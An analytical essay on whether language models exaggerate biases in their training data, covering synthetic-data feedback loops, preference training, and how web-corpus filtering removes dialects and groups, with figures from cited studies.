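A ten-point error about surgeons adds very little to the code length, so pretraining may leave such errors in place. These errors can either exaggerate a skew or reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with an invented language whose variety the researchers knew exactly. They trained 10,000 tiny language models on samples of 100 different sizes. Some models produced less variety than the language and others more, depending on the starting point and the amount of data. Krestnikov's smallest models also erred towards too much variety when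 they gave probability to wrong answers that their corpus didn't contain.

Exaggeration seems more likely when one group supplies few examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied models that mark short science answers by 13- and 14-year-olds in California. Students still learning English rarely got the top mark from human markers. For each of five questions, the researchers trained a model on about 1,400 marked answers, which would include at most a few dozen top-scoring ones by English learners. They defined amplification as

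(gap in top marks given by the model) − (gap in top marks given by people),

where the gap is the percentage of other students who get the top mark minus the percentage of English learners who do. The model's gap was 0.7 to 1.6 points wider than the human one, which is 3.4 to 9.0 per cent of the original gap. All five increases were statistically significant over ten training runs.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models learned what a good answer looks like mostly from fluent speakers' answers, because training weights every example equally, so a small group has little influence. They added 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners to each training set, which should reduce amplification if scarcity is the cause. Amplification fell clearly on three questions, barely changed on one and rose slightly on another, so the explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. A marking model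 also has to give a single score, like a program that always writes the most likely pronoun, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this from the effect of scarcity.

These models classify answers rather than write text, but the scarcity problem should also affect text generation, because the pretraining loss averages over all examples too.

### Training on the output of other models

Skews can build up if models learn from text that other models wrote. Suppose each new model trains only on text its predecessor wrote at a temperature of 0.7. The first model learns 70 per cent "he" from the human corpus and writes "he" 77 per cent of the time. The second learns 77 per cent and writes 85, and the third learns 85 per cent and writes 92.

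Human text slows this down considerably. If model output makes up a quarter of each new corpus and the rest is human text that keeps the 70/30 split, the share of "he" in the corpus levels off at about 72.5 per cent.

Plain sampling avoids the steady rise, but repeated training still loses rare material. A word that should appear once in 10,000 sentences has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000, and the next model can't learn it from that sample. Researchers call this gradual loss model collapse. The share of "he" would also change from one generation to the next, but on average it would be as likely to rise as to fall, so this is not systematic amplification.

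In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether repeated training strengthens gender stereotypes. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, and 27,752 human-written biographies spread equally over 28 professions. They continued pretraining the model on these biographies, had it write new ones at a temperature of 0.9, and used those as the next training text, repeating the process for five rounds. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies. In another, it wrote whole ones after seeing three real examples. The researchers either kept training the same model or started each round from a fresh copy.

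To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies from outside the training set and asked it to choose between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. They compared its accuracy on men and women in each profession, then combined the differences into a single gap, shown here in percentage points:

| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
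|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued openings, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued openings, fresh copy | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Whole biographies, fresh copy | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

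The gap stayed above its starting level in every round with synthetic text, but not with human text, so the synthetic text probably caused the increase. When the same model kept training on continued openings, the gap between how well it recognised female and male nurses grew from 9 points to 43 in favour of women. But the gap for surgeons, which had been 4 points in favour of men, disappeared.

The fall to 13.5 for whole biographies isn't good news, because by then that model scored 24.6 per cent on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing would give about the same score.

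Proskurina and colleagues stress that bias increased while perplexity, another way of expressing the code length, kept improving. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the model predicted human writing. The model's MMLU score fell from 42 to 32 per cent over five rounds of continued openings, which would have given an attentive developer some warning.

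Their gap also differs from amplification as defined above, because it measures how well the model recognises men and women in each job rather than how often it writes about them. When the model continued real openings, those openings largely determined how many of the nurses it wrote about were women, because many already contained "he" or "she".

A skew doesn't have to grow. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), Kovač, Perez and colleagues ran chains of 20 generations on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, training a small base model in each generation on a mixture of human text and text from earlier generations. On one large set of tweets, quality and variety hardly fell when a sixteenth of the newly added text was synthetic. They fell more when the synthetic share was an eighth or a quarter, and the decline levelled off once the share reached about a half.

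Collections of human text with a varied vocabulary also deteriorated more, while those that were better written or had more varied subject matter deteriorated less. When the models trained on all three kinds of text together, the properties of one kind had little influence on the others, so one part of the web could deteriorate while another stayed much the same.

Kovač and colleagues also mixed left-wing and right-wing tweets by American senators in five proportions, from all right-wing to all left-wing. Over the generations, the all-right and all-left sets became more moderate. A moderately left-wing mixture moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one ended up leaning left.

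The surgeon example can't explain these results, because by its logic every majority would grow. The researchers observed neutral tweets gradually replacing extreme ones, but that alone wouldn't turn a right-wing lean into a left-wing one. All the results would fit a pull towards a point somewhat left of centre. Each generation started from a fresh base model, so the pull might come from leanings those models already had. It might also come from the language model that rated the tweets, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

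### Raters who prefer the familiar

Post-training can make a model favour its most likely outputs, much as sampling at a low temperature does. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to what they call typicality bias. People who compare answers for preference training tend to favour familiar text, as psychologists would expect, and the model learns to produce more of it.

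A simplified calculation shows why this amplifies skews. In a common form of preference training, the software tries to raise the average score r(y) that a reward model gives to answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The best compromise gives each answer a probability

π(y) ∝ q(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where q(y) is its probability in the starting model. Now take two equally good answers, and suppose that the raters' liking for the familiar adds α ln q(y) to each score. Substituting this gives

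π(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β).

This is the same temperature formula, with T = 1 / (1 + α/β). If α equals β, the effective temperature is 0.5, and a 70/30 split becomes 84/16. Setting the sampling temperature to 1 no longer helps, because the model's own probabilities have changed.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports finding typicality bias in real preference datasets. As a remedy that needs no retraining, it proposes asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. A model that always makes the surgeon a man when asked for one story might still report a 70/30 split of men to women when asked for the distribution.

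Later work supports the idea that assistants have learned more variety than appears in their output. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) locates this sampling failure in the model's probabilities, before any decoding rule applies, and links it to post-training. The failure can mislead researchers who use models in place of survey respondents. If 60 per cent of a population supports a policy and the model answers "support" every time, the simulated survey shows unanimous support. That result looks like political bias, even though the model might have given the right percentage if asked for it directly.

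The cause is still in dispute. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists typicality bias and "sharpening" as proposed explanations. It also cites evidence that the collapse gets worse at every stage of post-training. Some of those stages don't use raters' preferences, so those preferences are probably not the only cause.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, a model's answers all meant essentially the same thing for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA. But that benchmark tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and a model that always answered correctly would also show no variety. The result is therefore weaker evidence about contested questions, where variety is desirable.

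Raters can also pass on preferences unrelated to familiarity. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in reward models to small imbalances between the chosen and rejected answers in their training data, and suggests that standard preference training magnifies them. In all these cases, the assistant's extra skew comes from post-training, so it is not evidence about whether compressing the corpus was neutral.

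### Comparing like with like

Some reported amplification comes from comparing a model with the wrong part of its training data. Seshadri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on public pictures and captions. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used a classifier to label the people as men or women. They used the same method to label training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. On average, the generated images were 12.57 points more skewed than the training images.

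However, people writing captions often mention a person's sex when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68 per cent of the captions for female mechanics gave the mechanic's sex, compared with 30 per cent for male mechanics. The test prompts never gave it, so it is fairer to compare the generated images with training images whose captions don't give it either. Women appeared in 25 per cent of all the training images of engineers, but in only 10 per cent of those whose captions left out the person's sex. The model's images of engineers were also 10 per cent female, so by this comparison it did not amplify the skew in its training data.

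| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Without words for the person's sex | 8.66 |
| Most similar in wording to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar, and without words for the person's sex | 4.35 |

The remaining 4.35 points could be real exaggeration or a mismatch that the selection missed. A mismatch seems more likely, because Seshadri and colleagues found minimal amplification when they used the training captions as prompts.

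The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a corpus mentions 100 surgeons, 70 of them men and 30 women, but introduces 20 of the women as "the female surgeon". Of the 80 introduced only as "the surgeon", 70 are men, or 87.5 per cent. A faithful model given the prompt "the surgeon said that" should write "he" 87.5 per cent of the time. If this is compared with the 70 per cent of all surgeons in the corpus who are men, the model would seem to amplify the skew by 17.5 percentage points, although it has matched the relevant sentences exactly.

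*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) has a similar problem. ClinicalBERT is a language model trained on notes from a Boston hospital to fill in missing words. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and measured how this changed the probability of words such as "requested" and "refused". He then checked whether the notes showed a difference in the same direction. He reports that 21 of 32 significant findings contradict the notes, and concludes that most of the model's bias comes from the model itself.

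A contradiction here means that the model is skewed in the opposite direction from the notes, so it isn't amplification. "Refused" appears about twice as often in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients, but the model made the word less likely for Black women than for white men, which if anything reverses the skew.

The figure of 65.6 per cent is also doubtful. The paper's tables list only 17 significant findings, not 32, and the comparison with the notes seems to use very little text. Every word rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 tokens, which suggests a sample of about 2,100 tokens. The rates for Black patients suggest a sample of about 13,000 tokens that contains "agreed" seven times. One fewer use would have reversed the difference from white patients and removed two of the contradictions.

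The comparison is also uneven because the word rates cover everything in the notes about a group, whereas the model was given sentences with an explicit label such as "Black female patient". Soetan acknowledges that such labels may be rare in the notes and that overall word rates ignore context. The audit is a reason to check what ClinicalBERT has learned, but it can't show how much of the model's bias came from the notes.

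### The claim that models typically exaggerate

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) make the much broader claim that studies typically find effects "exaggerated relative to the training data and the humans who produced it". To support the part about training data, the five studies they cite would have to compare a model's output with its corpus.

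The commentary gives no figures from a training corpus for any of these studies. One is about GPT-4o, whose corpus OpenAI has not published. Others deal with moral decisions, judgements of faces and prejudice against African American English, and when the commentary describes an exaggeration in such studies, it is relative to human answers or attitudes. The remaining study, on image generators, compared generated images with American labour statistics, although Stable Diffusion's training data were public. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say later in the commentary that nearly all the research they discuss was done without access to training data.

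Labour statistics can't replace the corpus as the baseline for measuring amplification. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's surgeons are men, but "he" follows "the surgeon said that" 70 per cent of the time in the corpus. A model that reproduced this rate would exceed the statistics by ten points without amplifying anything. If the corpus were evenly split and the model wrote "he" 60 per cent of the time, its output would match the statistics, and the comparison would miss ten points of amplification.

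Comparisons with people have a similar weakness. The volunteers in a psychology experiment didn't write the corpus, and people may write things online that they wouldn't say to a researcher. A model that reproduced such writing faithfully would seem more prejudiced than the volunteers. The comparison can't show where the difference came from, but it can still help someone decide whether to let a model screen job applicants, since it shows whether the model would be worse than a person.

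Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite better evidence that models can acquire biases their corpora don't contain. In one experiment, language models repeatedly chose between candidates from social groups that were new to the models, so their corpora contained no opinions about those groups to exaggerate. The researchers controlled the candidates' actual quality, but the models still came to favour some groups over others.

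## How text is chosen for training

A faithful model reproduces the skews of its corpus, which depend partly on how developers choose the text. Developers discard nearly everything they collect. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) reduced 240 trillion tokens of web text to a corpus of 3.8 trillion, about 1.6 per cent of the original. Much of what they discarded was probably spam, copies and broken text, but somebody had to decide what counted as spam or a copy.

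### From web page to corpus

Suppose a student at a small rural school in the United States writes a column for the school newspaper's website. She writes in the first person about the school's sex education classes and quotes her grandmother, who speaks a local dialect. The column has to get through about seven steps to reach a training corpus, though developers order the steps differently and some skip a few.

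Most web text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly downloads billions of public web pages and gives the copies away. Its software finds pages by following links and skips sites whose owners opt out. The crawl misses private messages, anything else behind a login, and everything people say but never write down. Developers who start with it have judged that public, linked pages can stand in for human writing in general. The student's column gets in if the crawler can find the school's website. She will probably never know, since most people whose writing is used to train language models have neither agreed to it nor heard about it (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*).

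Next, a program extracts the text from the page's code, which also contains menus, adverts and cookie notices. Li and colleagues found that the choice of program affects how well a model performs. They trained models on the same pages, processed by three different programs, and scored them on a set of 22 tests they call Core, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training on Common Crawl's ready-made text gave a score of 20.7, and training on text from the two stricter programs gave 24.1 and 24.5. Choosing a program means judging which parts of a page count as its content. Readers' comments are a difficult case, and researchers showed in 2026 that outsiders can place text in training corpora through public comment sections.

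Language detection comes third. Software estimates how likely a page is to be in a given language, such as English, and the developer sets the minimum score for keeping it. This assumes that a page has one main language and that its writers use something close to the standard form. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. Language detectors were among the filters that gave it lower scores than the English of most white Americans. The student's column should pass unless it includes long quotations from her grandmother.

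Text is also filtered by fixed rules, such as blocklists of forbidden words. The best-known blocklist came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock and consists mostly of sexual vocabulary. Google researchers used it to build C4, a widely used corpus, and dropped every page that contained a listed word. "Sex" is one of the words the list catches most often, so a column containing it would be removed. Using the list this way reflects a judgement that removing pornography justifies losing every harmless page with a listed word. A 2021 study of C4 by Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the list also removed non-pornographic writing by and about gay people.

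If the developer uses a milder list, the column moves on to deduplication, which removes copies and near-copies. This makes the corpus more varied and the model less likely to memorise passages. It also changes the frequencies that the model learns, because a news agency report that 300 local papers printed now counts once. Developers who deduplicate have judged that the number of copies of a text should have little effect on how much a model learns from it. This reduces the influence of a government that makes many newspapers print the same script, but also of a petition that thousands of people posted because they agreed with it.

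A quality classifier then scores each remaining page, and the developer keeps the pages above some threshold. Li and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent.

Finally, developers decide how much of the corpus should come from each source. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, give the proportions for one version of Dolma, an open corpus:

| Source | Share of tokens (%) |
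|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 74.6 |
| Computer code | 13.4 |
| C4 | 6.5 |
| Reddit | 2.9 |
| Academic papers | 2.3 |
| Out-of-copyright books | 0.2 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.1 |

A model trained on this mixture sees about 29 times as much text from Reddit, a discussion site, as from Wikipedia. No formula gives the right ratio, so developers usually try several mixtures and compare test scores. The best mixture also depends on the earlier steps. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the text with Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources, the score rose by 2.2 points for a model trained on C4 but fell by 1.2 for one trained on their own filtered web text.

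### Whose writing is on the web

Roughly 40 per cent of the pages in recent crawls are in English. Well under one per cent are in Hindi, though more than half a billion people speak it.

A few countries and a few websites also dominate the English text that developers have used as an example of good writing. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports where the documents in OpenWebText, a public imitation of that corpus, came from. One per cent of OpenWebText's 311,000 sites supplied 75 per cent of its documents. The ten largest sites, which include the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*, supplied about a tenth, and all ten are British, American or Canadian. The people who chose the links were also unrepresentative, since 71 per cent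 of Reddit's users in 2016 were men and 59 per cent were under 30.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) looked for named people in English pages from Common Crawl's August 2024 release. They used Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to look up each person's sex and origin. In an average sample, 67 per cent of the mentions were of Western men, 17 per cent of Western women, 12 per cent of men from former colonies or from minorities such as African Americans, and 4 per cent of women from the same places and groups.

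These figures cover people mentioned in the text, not its authors, and only those whom Wikidata lists. Wikidata has more men than women and more Westerners than others, so the crawl may be somewhat less skewed than these figures indicate. Nobody can count the authors directly, because most web pages don't record who wrote them.

### How a classifier learns what "quality" is

To build a quality classifier, a developer collects a set of good documents and a set of ordinary web pages, then trains the classifier to tell which set a document came from. The ordinary pages are usually a random sample of the crawl, not pages someone marked as bad, and some are excellent. So the classifier's score measures how much a page resembles the good examples.

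Code length gives an exact way to put this. If the piles are the same size, the ideal classifier's score for a document x is

log₂ [P(good pile | x) / P(ordinary pile | x)] = L_ordinary(x) − L_good(x),

where L_good(x) is the number of bits needed to store x using a perfect model of the good pile, and L_ordinary(x) is the same for the ordinary pile. A page scores well if knowledge of the good examples helps to compress it.

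As a simplified example, suppose "I" is twice as common in ordinary pages as in the good examples, "according" is twice as common in the good examples, and all other words are equally common in both. Each "I" then lowers a page's score by one bit, and each "according" raises it by one. If the student's column has three "I"s and one "according", its score is −2. That makes the odds one to four, so the classifier gives the column a 20 per cent chance of belonging with the good examples. If she rewrites it in the third person, without any "I", the score is +1 and the chance rises to 67 per cent, although the information is the same.

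OpenAI used a classifier of this kind for GPT-3, its 2020 model. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, using Wikipedia, a collection of books and OpenWebText as the good examples. Their version classified 91.7 per cent of a test set correctly. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers.

Newspapers from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas got higher average scores. Each effect was modest once the researchers controlled for the others. The average score rose by one percentage point for every 14-point increase in the share of the county's population living in urban areas, every 17-point increase in the local share of adults with degrees, or every doubling of local house prices. School size also had an effect, and the effects add up. By the researchers' figures, the newspaper of a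 2,000-pupil school in a fully urban county, where 70 per cent of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000, should score about 15 points higher than that of a 250-pupil school in a fully rural county, where 15 per cent have degrees and the typical home costs $100,000.

A school's background still explains only about 14 per cent of the variation between newspapers. Subject and style have larger effects. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election would score 35 points higher than one about food, and one using "I", "we" or "you" would score 5 points lower than one without them. The study also doesn't cover the poorest schools, which may not have a website, or the web outside school newspapers.

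Some of the newspapers from richer schools probably were better, so Gururangan and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with other measures of quality. Articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as unreliable scored about the same as articles from reliable ones. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than amateur fiction. For essays from an English exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended mostly on the question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored far higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which invited personal stories. The classifier therefore measured resemblance to its examples and very little of what a reader would call quality.

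### Newer examples of good writing

Li and colleagues chose their good examples by testing what worked. About half of their 400,000 training documents were good examples, from two sources. One was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, mostly written by earlier language models. The other was highly rated posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They compared this with more traditional choices by training a 7-billion-parameter model on the top 10 per cent of pages under each classifier:

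| Good examples | Core score | Score on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic instructions and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| A mixture like GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4 |

(Guessing gives 25 per cent on MMLU, so the last column shows less than the first.)

"Quality" here means that a page helps a model do well on tests. The researchers report that human judgements of quality were of little use for finding such pages. A filter that kept the pages with the most important incoming links did worse than no extra filter.

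This choice of examples makes pretraining less distinct from post-training. A page is more likely to enter the corpus if it resembles an assistant's answer or a popular Reddit explanation. Even before post-training, then, the base model learns from text selected partly for sounding like an assistant. It is unclear whether this also brings in an assistant's opinions, because the experiments measured test scores and not attitudes.

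Other developers use a language model to judge pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a popular open corpus, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller classifier was trained to imitate its ratings. Pages usually need a score of at least 3 to be included. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether this classifier and two similar ones respond to content or to style. They had another language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same.

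The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two classifiers' scores rose by about 0.4. Between 5 and 7 per cent of all the pages went from failing to passing, depending on the classifier. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined, from science to books and literature.

A clearer page may be more educational, and a language model asked only to change the style can also correct mistakes or add facts. So not every page that passed the cutoff did so unfairly. But the Llama judge seems too generous. Master's students who rated 100 documents by the same criteria gave scores 0.77 points lower on average. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. They also warn that people with an agenda could rewrite their text in the same way to get it past a filter.

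Seo and colleagues describe a filter that needs no examples of good text and only counts words. It works out how common each token is in the whole corpus, then calculates the average logarithm of each document's token frequencies and how widely those frequencies vary. It discards documents far from the median on either measure. The idea is that normal prose has a fairly steady mix of common words such as "the" and rarer ones such as "president", while spam and broken text don't.

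This filter measures every document against the majority, though it may seem neutral because nobody has to define good writing. The researchers added Chinese Wikipedia to an English corpus and treated the 10 per cent of documents furthest from the median average as noise. When the Chinese text was 1 per cent the size of the English text, nearly all of it counted as noise. Above 20 per cent, it was no more likely to count as noise than a random document.

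Seo and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a model can't learn Chinese from a few pages. That is reasonable if the aim is a good English model. But somebody decided how much Chinese to include, and the filter's quality rating of those pages depends on that decision. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that any filter that removes outliers may discard valuable writing in minority languages.

### Which dialects and people disappear

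Deas and colleagues searched 12 open corpora for African American Language. They used a classifier that had learned from Twitter posts which words are typical of African American users.

| Corpus | Documents detected as African American Language (%) |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18 |
| Dolma | 0.12 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12 |
| C4 before the blocklist | 0.11 |
| C4 | 0.07 |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03 |
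| DCLM-Baseline, the corpus by Li and colleagues (sample) | 0.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009 |

RedPajama-v2 was filtered relatively little, while FineWeb-Edu contains only the FineWeb pages that its classifier rated as educational. By these figures, that classifier step cut the dialect's share by a factor of about 30. The RedPajama-v2 figure is the least certain, because its margin of error is half its size and the paper's counts, 684,099 documents out of 176 million, would give 0.39 per cent.

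The detector also makes many mistakes. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics checked 1,054 of the texts it found in C4. They saw features of the dialect in 45 per cent of those where the detector was only just confident and 23 per cent of those where it was most confident. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share in C4 could therefore be less than half the figure in the table. But the detector will also have missed documents mostly in standard English with some dialect, so the figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

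Even among the texts in C4 that did show features of the dialect, the annotators thought 51 per cent were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a human, and others were by companies imitating the dialect to sell things. About 12 per cent of the documents detected in C4 shared long strings of words with hip-hop lyrics. A model that faithfully reproduced the patterns in this text would learn the dialect partly from advertising copy and songs, so it wouldn't accurately reflect how people talk to each other.

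C4's blocklist removed about 8 per cent of all documents, but about 37 per cent of those that the detector had marked as African American Language. Many of these contained slurs or pornography that few people would object to removing, and some were only lists of rappers' names. Still, a gap that size is hard to explain by detector errors alone.

Deas and colleagues also scored texts from RedPajama-v2 with 16 automatic filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. This result is uncertain because they used only texts that the detector rated at least 80 per cent likely to be in the dialect, and in C4 the annotators confirmed fewer than a third of such texts. Some of the low scores may therefore have been justified. The dialect texts were also shorter, averaging about 510 words against 785, and some quality filters give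 longer texts higher scores. Two of the three exceptions among the filters used Wikipedia as a source of good examples, so a preference for Wikipedia's style doesn't necessarily work against this dialect.

Women and men lose out to different kinds of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of a corpus. Some developers use blocklists or classifiers, while others rely on trusted sources, lists of banned websites or human reviewers. Newer reports tend to say less about filtering, and those for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention a method. The researchers tested seven filters on mentions of named people in Common Crawl. The table gives the percentage of mentions that five of them removed:

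| Filter | Western men | Western women | Other men | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| List of racist and sexist slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as good examples | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as good examples | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

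Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women the most. That is true of the word lists and toxicity classifiers, but the quality classifiers removed more mentions of men, and they removed far more text. Women made up 21.5 per cent of all mentions before filtering. The Shutterstock list would reduce that to 21.2 per cent, and the OpenWebText classifier would raise it to 24.7. The researchers set the quality classifiers aside because these filters don't target harmful text, but the mentions they remove are still missing from the corpus.

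Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common occupations before filtering. So part of the gap between men and women comes from removing pornography, which the filters were meant to remove. Quality classifiers could not replace the harm filters. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85 per cent of all sentences but about 90 per cent of those that the other filters had marked as harmful, so the remaining text was slightly more harmful on average.

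*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar audit of sentences that mention someone's gender or origin. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8 per cent of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those about people who aren't transgender. It flagged 61.4 per cent of the sentences about women and 47.3 per cent of those about men.

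These rates appear to cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, since no blocklist removes half of the web. Within that set, the Shutterstock list usually flagged the sentences about transgender people. The rates don't measure how often filtering would remove such sentences from an ordinary crawl. They also don't separate pornography from other text, which could contain the same words. The list of slurs, which has few words related to transgender people, flagged 3.5 per cent of sentences about them and 5.7 per cent of sentences about others.

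To check the filters, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged, including a review that described a lesbian and a drag queen as the most compelling characters. But the researchers chose many of the sentences because the pretraining filters disagreed on them with guardrails, the models that screen an assistant's prompts and answers. Such sentences are more likely to be borderline, so the figure probably overstates how often filters make mistakes. It also reflects the values of two people. One annotator worried that removing an advertisement for call girls could leave sex workers unrepresented, but many other readers would have deleted it.

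### The case for filtering

Developers filter text because it improves models' results on their own measures. Li and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models in the same way on differently filtered text. The model trained on text filtered only by rules and deduplication had a Core score of 27.5, and adding their quality classifier raised the score to 30.2. Their final 7-billion-parameter model scored 64 per cent on MMLU, while Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 66 per cent but took 6.6 times as much computing to train. Needing less computing is also fairer in one sense, because it lets universities and smaller companies build models.

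Filtering can also make models less unpleasant. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from the corpus made models produce less of it. The models also scored lower on other tests, and Stranisci and Hardmeier note that the models became worse at recognising toxic language. Models trained this way may therefore be poor at moderating content.

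However, a higher test score shows only that a filter kept what the tests reward, not that it lost nothing else of value. Deas and colleagues point out that common tests come from sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American Language. A filter could therefore remove every document in the dialect without lowering the score. Li and colleagues say that their own benchmark should expand to cover fairness, safety and more languages.

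The best filter also depends on the choice of tests. Seo and colleagues compared filters on 20 tests, again scored from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a random half of a Dolma sample averaged 5.8, and one trained on the half chosen by their word-counting filter averaged 9.2. But the random half did best on mathematics and other symbolic problems, with 13.2 against 11.1. The researchers think the filters removed some of the little mathematics and code in the sample.

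### Would an unfiltered crawl be neutral?

Skipping the filters and using the whole crawl would not free a developer from making a judgement. A model could be faithful to the crawl, but the crawl isn't a representative sample of what people think or how they speak. It covers those who publish on the open web, mostly in a few languages, and whoever publishes more pages makes up more of it. A shop whose software generates a million product pages has 5,000 times as many entries as a village history society with 200 pages.

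Gururangan and colleagues observe that nobody can collect a uniform random sample of everything people write, so some selection is inevitable. Even an "unfiltered" corpus has been through a crawler and a program that extracted its text. The random half in Seo and colleagues' experiment came from Dolma, whose developers had already removed a good deal of text. Leaving out the remaining filters gives more influence over the proportions to spammers and web designers, who weren't trying to represent anyone either.

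Removing C4's filters would restore about 166,000 documents that the detector marked as African American Language, although many would be song lyrics or lists of names. This would raise the share of such documents only from 0.07 to 0.11 per cent. In RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering, the share is still only 0.18 per cent. Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Most of the filters they tested were more likely to keep transcripts of African Americans in everyday conversation than tweets or lyrics, but such transcripts are rarely online, so a crawl will contain hardly any, even without filters.

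## What social media text does to a model

Social media is the closest thing on the web to everyday conversation. Crawlers collect some of it, because many forums and public posts can be read without logging in. Some training datasets, such as Dolma, also include Reddit as a separate source.

Developers can buy more social media text. Reddit announced an agreement with Google in February 2024 and another with OpenAI that May, giving both companies access to its posts. Reuters put the price of the Google agreement at about $60 million a year. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, accusing it of taking posts without a licence, which Anthropic disputes.

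Companies that own a social media platform can train models on their users' posts. Meta does this with public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and extended the practice to the European Union in May 2025. xAI, which makes the Grok models, bought X (formerly Twitter) in March 2025, and X's terms allow the company to train models on posts there. The leading commercial developers don't publish the make-up of their training text, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from social media.

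Social media also affects which other text a model is trained on. OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose about eight million web pages for GPT-2, so a handful of people could get a page included that none of them had written. Reddit's voters similarly influence how the DataComp-LM classifier rates pages they have never seen, because it learned partly from highly rated Reddit explanations.

### Who posts, and about what

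A model could match the posts on a platform exactly and still misrepresent its users' opinions, because a minority of users write most of the posts. The Pew Research Center reported in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 per cent of all tweets by American adults. Suppose 60 per cent of that quarter support some policy and 30 per cent of the other users do. Then 37.5 per cent of all users support it, but they write about 59 per cent of the tweets.

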